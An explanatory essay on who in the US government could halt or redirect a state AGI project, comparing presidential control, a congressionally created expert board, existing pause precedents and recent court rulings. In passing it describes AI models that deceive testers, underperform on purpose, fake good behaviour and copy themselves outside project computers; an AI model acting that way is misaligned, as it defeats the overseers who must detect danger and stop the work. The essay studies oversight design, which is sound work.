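# Who decides when a government AI project should halt or change course

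## What it means to halt or pivot a government AI project

A government AI project is a government-controlled programme to build advanced AI. Most proposals so far aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. No government has publicly confirmed running such a project, and most writing on how one might work concerns the United States.

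Private companies build today's most capable AI systems, and a government can in principle intervene if one of them ignores signs of danger. In a government project, the state that would order a halt is also the developer that wants the project to succeed. Someone inside the state would have to judge when evidence of danger is strong enough to stop or redirect the work. The dangers include theft of a model, misuse by the people who run it, and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

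### Halts, pauses and pivots

A halt is an order that stops the training or use of a system without setting a date or condition for resuming. A project might halt training because nobody can explain its model's behaviour. A pause is meant to end once a stated condition is met, such as engineers fixing a security flaw. A pivot changes the project's goal. For example, a project might give up the race to AGI and put its people to work on negotiating limits with other states and finding ways to check compliance. Halt authority is the recognised power to order a halt or pause and have people obey.

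The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, uses "Halt" more broadly in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), to mean a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI, perhaps for decades. The team wants states to prepare the means for this in advance, which it calls an "Off Switch". A government could halt its own project without either, but the team hopes that the people running a project would turn to a worldwide Halt if they found the project's path too dangerous.

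The MIRI team describes three ways a US project might come about. The government could create its own laboratory, nationalise existing developers, or partner with them, and a partnership might later turn into full nationalisation. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines the most centralised version, a single project under direct government control. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that even this might not require the state to own anything. The Defense Production Act lets the executive compel companies to accept national defence contracts and control the distribution of materials and services. A government that used it to claim most of the available computing power could in effect prevent anyone else from training a frontier model, though it is disputed whether this would work in practice without approval from Congress or the courts.

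How a government AI project is organised determines how far a stop order reaches. In a state laboratory, everyone who would have to stop is a government employee. A nationalised company has a new owner but may keep its old managers and their plans. Under a contract, officials can stop the work they pay for, but the company may still own the chips, employ the engineers and hold other models. Stopping the company's other work would require some further legal power.

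### Six steps from danger to a changed course

Someone has to detect the danger, report it, decide what to do, carry out the decision, keep the work stopped, and eventually restart it or pivot. A failure at any of these steps can leave the project on its old course.

The technical staff who work directly with the models are the ones who have to detect problems, and they may miss important ones. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that new abilities surprise even developers, that progress may come in jumps, and that the science of testing models is young. Danger can also arise during training or while staff use a model internally, so a test shortly before release may come too late. The MIRI team adds that a model may underperform on purpose, and it expects advanced systems to fake good behaviour convincingly. Haste makes all of this worse, because people racing to finish a project are reluctant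 to take the time needed to notice problems.

A finding then has to reach someone with the authority to halt the project. Hastings-Woodhouse would require technical teams to report at regular intervals, whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows an ability on a predetermined list. Such triggers are called thresholds, which are test results or events, fixed in advance, that set off a report or a stop. She would set the reporting threshold well below the pausing threshold, so that leaders hear of a danger before they must act on it. She also suggests an emergency channel modelled on CRITIC, the system that carries urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. Even with good channels, a manager can soften a warning before passing it on, or secrecy rules can keep it inside one unit.

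The decision can fail because nobody clearly holds the authority and each official waits for another, or because the official who clearly holds it has strong reasons to continue the project. The default also matters, because in a project with a fixed schedule the next training run starts unless someone decides to stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse would reverse that default with checkpoints, points in development that the project may not pass without approval. To pass one, the developers would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

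An order to cancel a training run does not by itself prevent staff from using the current model or letting copies of it write code for the next one. Where companies do the work under contract, the order has to reach every firm and data centre involved. It will have no effect on a copy that a spy has stolen or that the model has sent outside the project's own computers. Hastings-Woodhouse counts the latter as a risk even before training ends.

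The pressures that drove the work remain after it stops. Idle chips cost money, rivals keep working, and new leaders may not share the old leaders' fears. The MIRI team argues that if the main safety problems take years or decades to solve, a racing state will find it very difficult to halt for long enough.

The last step needs a restart rule, which sets out who may resume stopped work and what they must show first. Without one, whoever most wants to resume may do so, or a false alarm may block useful work because nobody has the power to lift the order. A pivot takes more preparation, because leaders need a workable alternative to move to. The MIRI team asks what would carry over from a racing project to one that seeks a moratorium, and how one national project could convince foreign ones to stop as well. It mentions a possible "verification megaproject" to check compliance around the world.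 Hastings-Woodhouse wants part of this work to begin while the AGI project is still running, with one division tracking rivals and planning for high-stakes diplomacy, and a separate project developing the technology for verification.

### The questions MIRI left open

In May 2025, the MIRI team raised three questions under the heading "Institutionally pivoting". The first was what chain of command would be best for detecting and responding to danger. The second was how to create incentives that would let a project change course, given that people in power may have to give that power up. The third was how the decision to pivot should be made and what authority different actors have over it.

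Even when the law is clear about who decides and a good chain of command gets them the evidence quickly, that person may have an incentive not to act on it, because they could lose a budget, a career's work or a military advantage. A rule that would work for an impartial decision-maker may therefore fail in practice.

The team did not answer the three questions, which are among about 400 in its agenda. The table of questions it considers most important includes how a national project would realise that its strategy is too dangerous, but not who would then decide what to do. The team also opposes such a project outright. It rates the risks of losing control of AI, of war and of a lasting authoritarian order as high, and presents its questions as a way to make a very unsafe undertaking marginally safer. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development,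 but she too wants its leaders to keep the option of abandoning the race. Their agreement is some support for keeping that option, but both start from the premise that nobody may know how to control such systems by the time someone can build them. Readers who think control will be easier will see less need for the option.

### Where things stand in late 2026

The best-known official proposal for a government AI project came in 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. Tegmark (2024), president of the think tank Future of Life Institute, called this a "suicide race" in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*. He argued that nobody can predict or control a system that outdoes people at AI research, and that a competitive race leaves no opportunity to learn how.

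The Genesis Mission comes closest in form to a government project. President Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 to connect the Energy Department's laboratories with industry and universities. According to Mother Jones, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Palantir and Amazon have committed more than $2.4 billion to it. Its declared purpose is to apply AI to energy, scientific discovery and national security rather than to build AGI.

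Politicians and commentators have also begun to discuss public ownership. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Trump said on 5 June 2026 that the government might take equity stakes in the large AI companies, a few days after Senator Bernie Sanders had argued along similar lines. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for full public ownership, while *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) argues against any such step. Owning some of a company's shares does not in itself give a government the right to stop a training run, but a "golden share" could. *Why we need a TVA for AI* (Kim) mentions proposals for such shares, which would give governments a veto when public safety is under threat.

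The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026 ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes it as a task force of senior officials led by Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff and coordinates the federal effort to keep the United States ahead. It will not be a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton*. It has 120 days to report on the risks of AI and on what responsibility the federal government should have. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* reports that the White House formally established the force for that period at its first meeting on 15 October. Counted from that day, the term ends on 12 February 2027. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay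 Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that, under the force's charter, officials can extend the term or move the work to an agency, and the force is to treat industry as the main manager of risk.

So far the force has dealt mostly with the reporting step. It is planning how companies would warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards), but it discussed no new laws at its first meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. It is unclear whether anyone on the force could order a stop. In MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*, Senator Mark Warner complained that nobody yet knew what authority Clayton's new role would carry, or whether it would include reviewing the most advanced models.

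On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own task force, which National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes as a body for coordinating law enforcement. Democrats won majorities in the midterm elections, as Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) noted, so a different Congress will be sitting when the task force's 120 days run out. Later that month, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. She was referring to development by companies, and the administration rejects even that kind of pause, arguing that a slowdown could give Chinese firms an advantage.

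None of these bodies or proposals is, on anything made public so far, a government AGI project.

### An invented case

There is no real project to examine, so this section uses a hypothetical one to show where the proposals differ. Suppose the United States runs a single AGI project and, in a week, will begin a training run larger than any before it. The monitoring team finds signs that the current model, which staff already use in their daily work, deceives its testers. The signs are not proof, and competent people on the project interpret them differently. According to intelligence estimates, the nearest rival is six months behind.

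If that estimate is right and the rival keeps its pace, a one-month pause would use up a sixth of the lead, and a halt of more than six months would use up all of it. But if the project goes ahead, the larger run may produce a model that deceives more skilfully, so that the next tests look reassuring only because the model has hidden the problem. Someone has to decide within days whether to halt, whether the order covers the model already in use, and what finding would allow the run to begin.

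Five positions compete over who that should be:

- The president should decide, because only an elected leader can weigh the test results against the intelligence and answer to voters for the outcome.
- A board of technical experts should hold a binding veto, because the judgement turns on evidence that few politicians can assess.
- Staff should be able to stop the work themselves, and thresholds fixed in advance should stop it automatically, because those closest to the model see the danger first and rules made early are harder to bend.
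- Congress, courts and inspectors should check the project from outside, because no executive should be the only judge of its own programme.
- No single government will reliably stop itself in the middle of a race, so the power to stop has to rest partly on arrangements between states.

They disagree on four questions. Do warnings reach someone who can stop the work? How many people should be able to stop it, and how many should have to agree to restart it? Will leaders stop when stopping means losing power? And does a rival's progress rule out a halt?

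## The case for leaving the decision with the president

Supporters of presidential control argue that a decision to halt always depends on secret intelligence and the chance of a deal with other countries, as well as on technical findings. In the United States, only the president is in charge of both intelligence and diplomacy. Experts can judge whether a model deceives its testers, but they were not elected to decide how much military risk a delay is worth.

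### A "sane chain of command"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the OpenAI team that worked on controlling superhuman AI, set out much of this argument in *The Project* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would have an AGI project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through contracts and a joint venture of companies rather than literal nationalisation. He presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also thinks the state should be in charge. He compares superintelligence, or AI much smarter than people, to nuclear weapons. Private firms make parts for those weapons but are never allowed to hold a finished one, and democracies have decided that elected governments should control the military. He finds it absurd that a chief executive or a nonprofit board might command something as powerful.

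Speed is a large part of Aschenbrenner's case. He expects a year in which the situation changes every week and leaders make life-or-death choices on ambiguous data. In his example, tests of whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended give unclear results, and delaying the next training run by three months would give more confidence. Then intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He fears that regulation, which would involve years of careful evaluations and safety standards, could not cope with this, and he compares the task to fighting a war. A president could hear the test results and the intelligence in one meeting and give an order the same day. Outside experts would need clearance before seeing the intelligence, and might never learn its sources.

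A president can also offer a rival a pause in exchange for concessions. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to lead a coalition of democracies and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with other countries if they give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety commitments. Only a government can make and enforce such a bargain. If a separate board could stop the American project on its own, the president would have less to offer, because the rival might get the pause for nothing.

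Aschenbrenner relies on existing checks to guard against the danger of putting so much power in the state's hands: the Constitution, the courts, and norms such as generals refusing unlawful orders. In a passage quoted in Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, he writes that these checks "have held for over 200 years". He says the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time they were tested, presumably referring to OpenAI's nonprofit board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and brought him back within days. But Aschenbrenner does not want the White House to act alone. He would have the Senate confirm the project's key officials, to avoid repeating the Manhattan Project, which Congress and even the vice president knew nothing about.

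His argument is stronger on why the elected government should outrank the companies than on who inside the government should order a halt. He admits that hardly anyone has worked out what a sane chain of command would look like. His argument is consistent with a chain that ends with the president alone, and also with one in which the president needs a second official's consent.

### What the executive branch can already stop

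The Constitution gives executive power to the president, who appoints the heads of departments and can dismiss them. Presidents steer agencies through executive orders, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turns into detailed instructions. These instructions can apply to AI systems already in use. Trump signed orders in July 2025 against what he called "woke" AI, and that December OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) set terms for the language models that agencies buy. Government Executive (2025) reported that agencies were to review their existing contracts, modify those that did not comply, and update their procedures by 11 March 2026. A president could stop much of a government AI project in the same way, although Congress limits presidents' power to withhold money it has approved.

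OMB's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), also sets a general rule for stopping AI that agencies use. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Its minimum practices require agencies to test such a system before deployment, have someone who took no part in its development review an assessment of its impact, and keep monitoring it after deployment. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they follow these practices, and they must safely discontinue any use that falls short. The December memo still refers agencies to these requirements.

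An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these rules for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that compliance would raise risks overall or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Each waiver must be recertified every year, and the officer can revoke it at any time. The agency must report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the waiver process carries over from the Biden administration and that the duty to disclose waivers is new. But the chief AI officer is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency, and so has a reason to want the system in use.

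This memo would mostly not apply to a government AI project. It does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, or most basic and applied research. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the risk practices. The legal definition of an agency also excludes government-owned laboratories that contractors run for national defence, such as Los Alamos and Livermore. The duty to discontinue applies to the use of a system, so it would not by itself prevent a training run.

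The Defense Department has stricter rules for weapons. Its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Designers must give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the limits its commanders intended must break off or request input from the operator. The department's AI principles, which the directive repeats, also require the ability to deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. Outside a few mainly defensive categories, an autonomous weapon needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need.

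The directive is a working example of a checkpoint, because it names the officials who must approve a project before it can proceed. But it too would leave out most of what an AGI project does. It excludes autonomous cyber capabilities and any system that is not a weapon, so it would not apply to a general model in training, even one able to break into computers.

In April 2026 Arthur Sidney, a lawyer and former congressional chief of staff, complained that agencies keep buying AI without settling who may stop it. In Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority*, he argues that advance approval helps little once staff suspect that a system no longer fits the assumptions on which it was approved. He wants someone in each agency to be able to halt a system without first going through legal, procurement and technical reviews. He also wants records of who chose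 to keep relying on it, and contracts that preserve the government's right to intervene. OMB's memo M-25-21 leaves the question he raises open, because it places the duty to discontinue a system on "the agency" without specifying who gives the order. Neither that memo nor the Defense Department's directive would oblige anyone to stop an AGI project, so the decision would go to the president by default.

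### The pause on gain-of-function research

The White House has previously stopped a line of research involving gain-of-function experiments, which alter viruses and other agents to give them new or stronger properties. Some of these experiments make a virus deadlier or easier to catch. They became controversial in 2011, when laboratories in Wisconsin and the Netherlands revealed that they were trying to make a lethal bird flu spread easily between ferrets.

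A run of accidents at the government's own laboratories in 2014 triggered the pause. *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted*, a news report reposted on the Infowarrior mailing list, describes three of them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accidentally exposed some of its staff to anthrax. It also sent another laboratory a dangerous flu virus instead of the harmless one that the laboratory had requested. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) found forgotten vials of smallpox that had been in a freezer for 50 years. These were failures of ordinary laboratory safety, but they led officials to reconsider whether the riskiest experiments were worth funding.

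The White House science office and the health department announced the pause on 17 October 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*. The U.S. Government (2014) immediately withheld new funding from projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. In an FAQ the next month, the U.S. Government (2014) said that it had stopped work under contract, but that the pause was voluntary for work under existing grants. Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported that the announcement surprised many researchers and left them unsure how to proceed.

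NIH first identified 18 projects that might fall under the funding pause. The final number was 21, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The head of a funding agency could grant an exception by finding in writing that the research was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Ten of the 21 projects, all on flu or MERS, eventually received one, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, which cites an interview with NIH director Francis Collins.

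From the beginning, the pause was set to end when the government adopted a new policy on such research. Officials expected this to take less than a year, but it took more than three. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, when the health department published its new framework. BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) explains that under this framework, an independent panel of experts assesses proposals involving the most dangerous enhanced pathogens before the department considers them. Projects that had stopped had to go through the new review before they could resume, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*.

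In May 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready, and to end such funding in countries such as China and Iran. His first administration had lifted the earlier pause.

Supporters of presidential control can point to several features of this episode. The executive branch stopped work across the country in a day, without new legislation and before any of the experiments had caused an outbreak. It also kept the pause in place through a change of president. But the pause worked through government funding, so it didn't affect privately funded research. Nearly half the projects went ahead under exceptions granted by the agencies that funded the research. The stakes were also much lower than in an AGI project, because officials were pausing a small group of scientific grants and contracts, and no rival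 state was about to gain a military advantage from the delay.

### The administration's case against pauses

Jay Clayton, the intelligence director who leads the Super Intelligence Force, rejected a pause on advanced models before Trump announced the force. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown so that developers could evaluate new models properly. Clayton responded in a CNBC interview on 30 September that no American should think this a good strategy. He argued that other countries would carry on while the United States held back (Riley, 2026, *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*).

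Clayton also argues, in comments published by Khaleej Times, that "not being first increases the identified and unidentified risks", particularly those from adversaries, and that being first would make the country better able to deal with them. This argument is persuasive when the danger comes from another state, because a country without comparable AI may be unable to detect or resist attacks that use it.

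He sees existing law as a large part of the answer. According to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he thinks consumer-protection and product-liability law, together with the Justice Department and other agencies, can deal with harms from AI. He compares this to the early days of aviation, when the country promoted both flying and safety. Under its charter, the force must plan for threats while preventing overregulation, and Riley reports that it will recommend ways for agencies to respond using their existing powers.

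The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that Trump called the AI companies' warnings "a hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard the nation needs is a strong and smart president. David Sacks, his former AI czar, argued that companies frightened by their own models can slow down without anyone's permission, and that they have a selfish reason to do so because a damaging cyberattack could expose them to massive liability.

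All of this concerns private companies and applies poorly to a government project. Fear of lawsuits may restrain a company, but a state project might have no customers, and people can sue the federal government only where it has consented. Being first also gives little protection against a danger that comes from the project's own model. Clayton's argument assumes that the United States can control what it builds, and that control is in doubt when staff report that a model deceives its testers.

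### Doubts about a single decision-maker

Presidents depend on advisers and can be slow to accept technical news. In Aschenbrenner's own account of the Manhattan Project, a committee formed after Einstein wrote to Roosevelt in 1939 but achieved little, and the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research after months of waiting. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable. The American committee ignored the British report for months, and the full-scale effort began only that December. Aschenbrenner tells this story to explain why governments start late, but it also suggests that a single line of command is fast only once the people at the top are convinced. A halt might require convincing them within days.

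Defenders can reply that any other decision-maker would rely on the same project staff, so the remedy is a better way to get warnings to the president. That is largely right, but the warnings would also have to get past advisers who have taken sides. According to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*, the president's science council will study AI risks for the force and consult Nobel laureates. Sacks, who leads that council, has already said that Amodei's call for a slowdown smacked of "regulatory capture", an attempt to use rules to hold back newer rivals.

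A president may also be too committed to the project to stop it, having promised to win the race and spent heavily on it. The usual answer is that presidents have a whole government to run and can give up one programme more easily than its director can, and that elections bring in successors who are less attached to it. The gain-of-function pause supports this a little, since officials suspended work that their own agencies were funding, although no president had staked a reputation on those experiments.

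The hardest objection to answer is that the president would benefit personally from controlling such a system. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) shares Aschenbrenner's view that a national project must move fast, but it also proposes safeguards, modelled on the nuclear chain of command, to keep any one person or group from using the technology unchecked. That chain of command is an awkward model, because a president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, argues that new laws alone could not control an executive branch equipped with superintelligence, and that legislators and judges would need their own AI to oversee it.

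Aschenbrenner warns that a company's chief executive could use superintelligence to overthrow the government without help from employees, since AI would have replaced most of them. If so, a president might not need the cooperation of generals either. That would weaken one of the checks Aschenbrenner relies on, the generals' willingness to refuse unlawful orders.

Supporters of presidential control answer that voters can punish a president who misuses the project but cannot punish a company or a board. This is an advantage when the public knows what happened, but it is much weaker when the project is secret, and weaker still in a second term, when the president cannot run for re-election.

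### The president in the invented case

Under this arrangement, the monitoring team would report signs of deception through the project's director to the president. The president could ask the intelligence agencies how sure they are that the rival is six months behind, and could sound out the rival about a matching pause. The president could then postpone the training run for a month and withdraw the current model from daily use in a single order, without needing anyone else's agreement.

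But nobody would have to ask the president either. The run would begin in a week unless someone intervened, and the director, who probably wants it to go ahead, would help shape the briefing. A president who shared Clayton's view might well let it proceed, since the signs are not proof and the lead is short. A more cautious president could order a pause, but exceptions could gradually undo it. If the order copied the 2014 rule's exemption for work urgently necessary for national security, almost everything in an AGI race would qualify.

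A president could fix some of this in advance without giving up any authority. One standing order could forbid any run above a certain size without the president's signature, and another could require the monitoring team to brief the president in person on the evidence before the president signs. The president could still sign, however weak the case for safety, and could cancel both orders.

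## The case for an expert board with a binding veto

If a president may approve a training run no matter how weak the case for its safety is, nobody inside the project can refuse. Supporters of an expert board want Congress to give people who understand the evidence the right to refuse. Few politicians can tell whether a model is safe or only faking good behaviour in its tests. Their advisers might be able to, but many of them would work for the project. Members of a separate board could examine the same evidence without having committed to delivering the next model.

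The Manhattan Project also offers a historical reason to make the board's decisions binding. In 1945 its civilian Interim Committee advised the president on nuclear energy and the use of the bomb, and a panel of four physicists advised the committee. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the physicists were not full members and that nobody had to follow their recommendations. Officials set up the panel partly to appease scientists who feared an arms race with the Soviet Union. The Franck Report and the Szilard Petition show that many of the project's scientists disagreed with the panel's consensus on using the bomb against Japan, but they had no power to prevent its use. An advisory panel can make a decision look scientifically approved without giving scientists any control over it.

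### A board created by Congress

In her 2025 report on a centralised AGI project, Hastings-Woodhouse draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to describe how a board with real control might work. No government has tried the design, so nobody knows how well it would work under pressure.

Congress would create the board by law, so a president could not abolish it by revoking an executive order. Civilians would lead it, despite the project's military importance, and its members would be technical experts who could examine a safety case closely. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites, as a model for appointments. The president nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. By law they must be respected experts in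 nuclear safety, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people for the president to consult.

The AGI board would have two main powers, to approve or forbid training a large model at a new level of computing power and to approve or forbid using a finished model for particular kinds of research inside the project. It would pay less attention to the small runs that developers use to adjust settings or find bugs. Its members would have the same access as on-site contractors to data centres, information and staff, and could require technical teams to report to them.

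Each large model would have to pass four kinds of checkpoint:

1. Before pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The plans would be final, but the run would not have begun.
2. After pre-training and before post-training, in which developers fine-tune the model for particular tasks and add safety features.
3. Before internal deployment, when the project's own staff start to use the model. The board could allow some uses and forbid others.
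4. Before any expansion of the model's permissions, such as access to more data, more computing power or new systems.

At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to give the board a safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to nuclear power, where reactor designers must show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. The board would set its own limits for AI, and might tolerate less risk of an irreversible loss of control than of some other harms. A team might argue from a thorough understanding of the model's inner workings, or from a mathematical proof that it is safe. The safety case would also have to include an emergency plan for dangers that appear once the model is in use. If the team could not make its case, the project could not proceed, even if this was only because nobody yet knew how to show that such a model is safe.

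The design would make it easier to stop the project than to continue it. Passing a checkpoint or resuming training after a pause would require a supermajority of the board. A simple majority would be enough for less risky, easily reversed decisions, such as approving a new way of testing models. The president could also order an immediate halt, and staff could trigger a short one, but the board would make the final decision to extend a pause or resume training.

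Hastings-Woodhouse wants to confine the board to technical safety as far as possible, partly to keep it from becoming too powerful. The board could halt a model's development, but policy officials and the project's geopolitics division would still decide whether to negotiate with a rival afterwards and how to use AI strategically.

### Separating the estimate from the decision

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a team that does nothing but monitor risk and would tell the board, before it votes, how dangerous the next step would be. At each checkpoint, the team would estimate the probability of each bad outcome that going ahead might cause, including loss of control and serious misuse, and forecast the risk several steps further on. Other people would manage the risk by choosing safety research, deciding whether to train a model, or starting talks with other countries.

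Hastings-Woodhouse takes the distinction between estimating a risk and managing it from a 1983 National Research Council report, which dealt mainly with how federal agencies handle hazardous chemicals. Estimating a risk means describing it as accurately as possible, while managing it involves value judgements about how much risk the benefits justify. If the same people do both, their wish to go ahead can affect the estimate, and outsiders have reason to distrust it. The council did not recommend separate staffs, because it feared that the two groups would communicate badly. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the stakes of AGI, and the chance that fear of a rival will distort the estimates, justify a full separation, and she suggests weekly meetings to keep the groups in touch.

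The team's figures would still be rough. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody has a well-established method for forecasting AI catastrophes, and that AI experts and professional forecasters disagree widely about them. She expects estimates of the next step to be more reliable than long-range ones. She also suggests the team could, with the board's permission, use the project's own models as forecasters. That would be unwise if staff suspected the models of deceiving them.

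### What existing boards can compel

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the closest existing equivalent to an expert board with a binding veto. Its five commissioners set binding rules for reactor safety, and a commercial power plant needs a licence from the commission to operate. Trump complained in an executive order that the commission had failed to approve commercial reactors in recent decades, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Whether or not it was fair, the complaint suggests that applicants could not bypass the commission.

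But a body can keep its powers while its members lose their independence. On 13 June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission whose term ran until 2029. It was the first such dismissal since the commission began in 1975. Utility Dive noted that it came less than a month after Trump had signed four orders to speed up nuclear power and restructure the commission. The White House did not accuse Hanson of misconduct or link his dismissal to any particular safety decision. In NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), a spokeswoman said that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". Hanson called the dismissal "contrary to existing law", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety* (2025). The remaining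 commissioners could see that they too might be dismissed if they disagreed.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Hastings-Woodhouse uses as a model for appointments, has much weaker powers. The Energy Department must give the board access to nuclear facilities and respond to its recommendations, but may reject them. The department must tell Congress how it is carrying out any recommendation it accepts, as it did in its latest annual report (Department of Energy, 2026). The board can therefore make officials explain themselves, and it still does some of this work. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) describes a report the board sent the department in October 2025 about the plutonium facility at Los Alamos.

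By then the board had almost run out of members. It needs three for a quorum, the minimum for formal decisions, and the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) reported that the board chair's retirement in January 2025 left only two. Another member's term ended in October, leaving one. The Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2025), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that the board could then lose its power to issue recommendations or hold hearings, and noted that this was its second loss of a quorum in two years. The departing member passed limited powers to senior staff, including the power to demand reports from the department, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). Leaving seats empty weakened the board without anyone being dismissed, and the department could carry on because its work had never needed the board's consent.

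According to The Decoder, managers brief OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee on safety tests before major releases, and the committee, together with the company's full board, can delay a release until its concerns are resolved. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee, and its first members included a retired general and a former Sony executive. It is hard to find a documented case of the committee delaying a release against the managers' wishes. In a government project, a power only over releases would also leave training and internal use unchecked. Altman's return to OpenAI after the board dismissed him also showed that a formal right may have little effect when the organisation will not go along with it.

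ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models and is now called METR, appointed a committee to oversee its own riskier experiments. METR's *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* explains that members may advise the group and criticise it in public, but cannot make binding decisions. Public criticism can embarrass an organisation into changing course, but members of a board inside a classified project could not use it without breaking secrecy.

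### Can the president dismiss the board?

A veto is worth little if the president can dismiss anyone who uses it. For 90 years, Congress protected the members of many independent agencies by letting presidents remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ended that protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices business practices, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 because keeping them was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. Six of the nine justices ruled in his favour and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed the protection.

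Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be free to remove anyone who exercises it. The Federal Trade Commission exercises that power by issuing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them in federal court. Roberts also argued that voters can hold someone responsible only if they know who is in charge. That argument supports presidential control, because a president could otherwise blame an unelected board for a halt that went wrong.

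The ruling does not directly cover other agencies. But the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar bodies at will, and National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) counts the NRC among them. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the removal protection of Federal Reserve governors, citing a "distinct historical tradition" that goes back to the first national banks and that an AGI board would lack.

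The board's supporters could also argue that the Supreme Court described executive power mainly as the power to carry out laws against private parties, whereas the board would govern the government's own programme. That seems unlikely to persuade the justices, since deciding what an executive programme may do looks even more like running the executive branch. The Court distinguished executive powers from those of bodies that only investigate and inform, which may serve Congress instead. A board that only investigated might therefore keep its protection, but it would have no veto.

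A president who disliked the risk-monitoring team's estimates might be able to replace its staff as well as the board. In the ABA Journal, the Columbia law professor Gillian Metzger notes that the ruling makes no exception for the rules that protect civil servants from arbitrary dismissal, although other precedents still do.

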